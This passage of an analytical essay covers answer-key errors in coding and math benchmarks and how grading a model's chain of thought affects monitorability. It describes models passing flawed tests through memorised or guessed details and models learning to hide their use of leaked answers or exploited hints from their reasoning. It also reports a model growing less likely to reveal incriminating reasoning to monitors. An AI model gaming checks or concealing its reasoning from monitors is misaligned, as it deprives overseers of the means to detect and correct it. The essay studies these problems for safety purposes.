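These errors differ from the ones Zhang studied, in which weak tests accepted wrong programs. If a training set contained the `get_annotation` task and only one of 16 correct programs happened to use the right name, GRPO would give that program an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. The model would learn to prefer that program over the other 15 only because of the name it used. If no program used the right name, the task would have no effect on the model.

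Memory can also help a model pass a faulty test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description left out, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the project's release notes. All the models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks.

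OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew this advice in July 2026. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Software agents inspected the flagged tasks, and a researcher then judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. A separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This could be too low, because any faulty tasks the filter missed were not reviewed closely. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about one person's audit of the whole set, classes 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. That audit has had less scrutiny, and it counts a narrower kind of fault.

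The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests cover too little of the requested feature. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents found it in 4.1%. A model could also pass a broken task by guessing or remembering what an unreasonable test requires.

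Keys written by experts have errors too. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The announcement doesn't categorize the errors, so 42% is not necessarily the share of wrong final answers.

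All three are evaluation sets, so their error rates are weak evidence of the rate in any company's training data. Training sets are usually much larger, so each entry probably gets less attention, but many of the questions are easier to answer and check. The experiments with corrupted keys showed that the harm from wrong labels depends on whether the errors push the model in a consistent direction. The audits show that a key can still contain serious errors after several experts have checked every entry.

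The audits also show that an answer key may not be fully independent of models. OpenAI and Epoch AI both used AI systems to find errors in answers that people had written, just as DeepSeek used a model to write tests. People still made the final judgments in OpenAI's audit, and Epoch AI planned a thorough human review before releasing new scores. If a company relied on the model under training to correct the key used to train it, mistakes shared by the model and the key would be hard to notice.

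### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

Even a perfect answer key doesn't settle whether developers should also reward good reasoning. They could do so with the rubric rewards of Mang and colleagues, for example, but one reason not to is that they want to read the reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that states its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that omits it.

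The update formula from the theory section shows how grading can interfere. Suppose two rationales $r_1$ and $r_2$ lead to the same accepted answer $y$, and a grader adds a score $S(r)$ for the reasoning to the gold reward. One full update then changes their relative probability to

$$\frac{\pi(r_1,y\mid x)}{\pi(r_2,y\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_0(r_1,y\mid x)}{\pi_0(r_2,y\mid x)}\;e^{(S(r_1)-S(r_2))/\beta}.$$

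Without a grader, the last factor is 1 and the ratio stays the same. Now suppose the answer to the dog question has leaked into the prompt. In $r_1$, the model writes that it used the leaked answer, while $r_2$ justifies "bark" without mentioning the leak. If the grader penalizes the use of leaked answers enough to make the last factor one half, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ start out equally common, their ratio is 1 to 32 after five updates. The model still uses the leak, but its reasoning now rarely reveals this.

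The same factor can also favor sound reasoning. If $r_1$ contains an invalid step and $r_2$ is sound, five updates make the sound rationale 32 times as common as the unsound one. But a developer who corrects the text also makes it weaker evidence of what the model did. Leaving the text ungraded avoids this pressure, but it leaves unsound reasoning uncorrected and does not guarantee that the model will disclose what it relied on. In tests by Chen and colleagues, models trained on answer-based rewards rarely mentioned the hints they had learned to exploit.

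According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward for helpfulness depended only on the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but the reward for harmlessness covered the reasoning too. Another reward depended on the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. In a separate test, this language reward slightly lowered performance, which DeepSeek accepted to make the text more readable. DeepSeek also filtered out samples with mixed languages or long paragraphs, which in effect grades the reasoning, since removing a sample is equivalent to giving it a reward of zero.

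OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, reports that the accompanying guidelines recommend hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders in future training. OpenAI's earlier runs did not always do this. In an announcement reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, OpenAI wrote that it avoids penalizing misaligned reasoning, but that graders had accidentally scored a limited amount of reasoning during the training of some released models.

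OpenAI found no clear evidence that accidentally grading chains of thought during RL had made the affected models less monitorable. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which makes the conclusion more credible than a self-report alone. Still, the lack of a visible effect from limited grading doesn't show that deliberate grading throughout a run would be harmless.

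Monitorability can also decline for other reasons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The system card, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI also says that the concerning results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol.

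The evidence is too thin to attribute this decline to answer-based rewards. OpenAI's earlier study of monitorability found no meaningful loss from reinforcement learning at the scale of the time, and the overview of Astra gives no cause. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra also uses a technique called recurrent depth, which makes its internal traces less legible. If so, the architecture could have caused the decline, either alone or together with the rewards. OpenAI has since written that it evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. Such measurements could show whether the decline begins during reinforcement learning.
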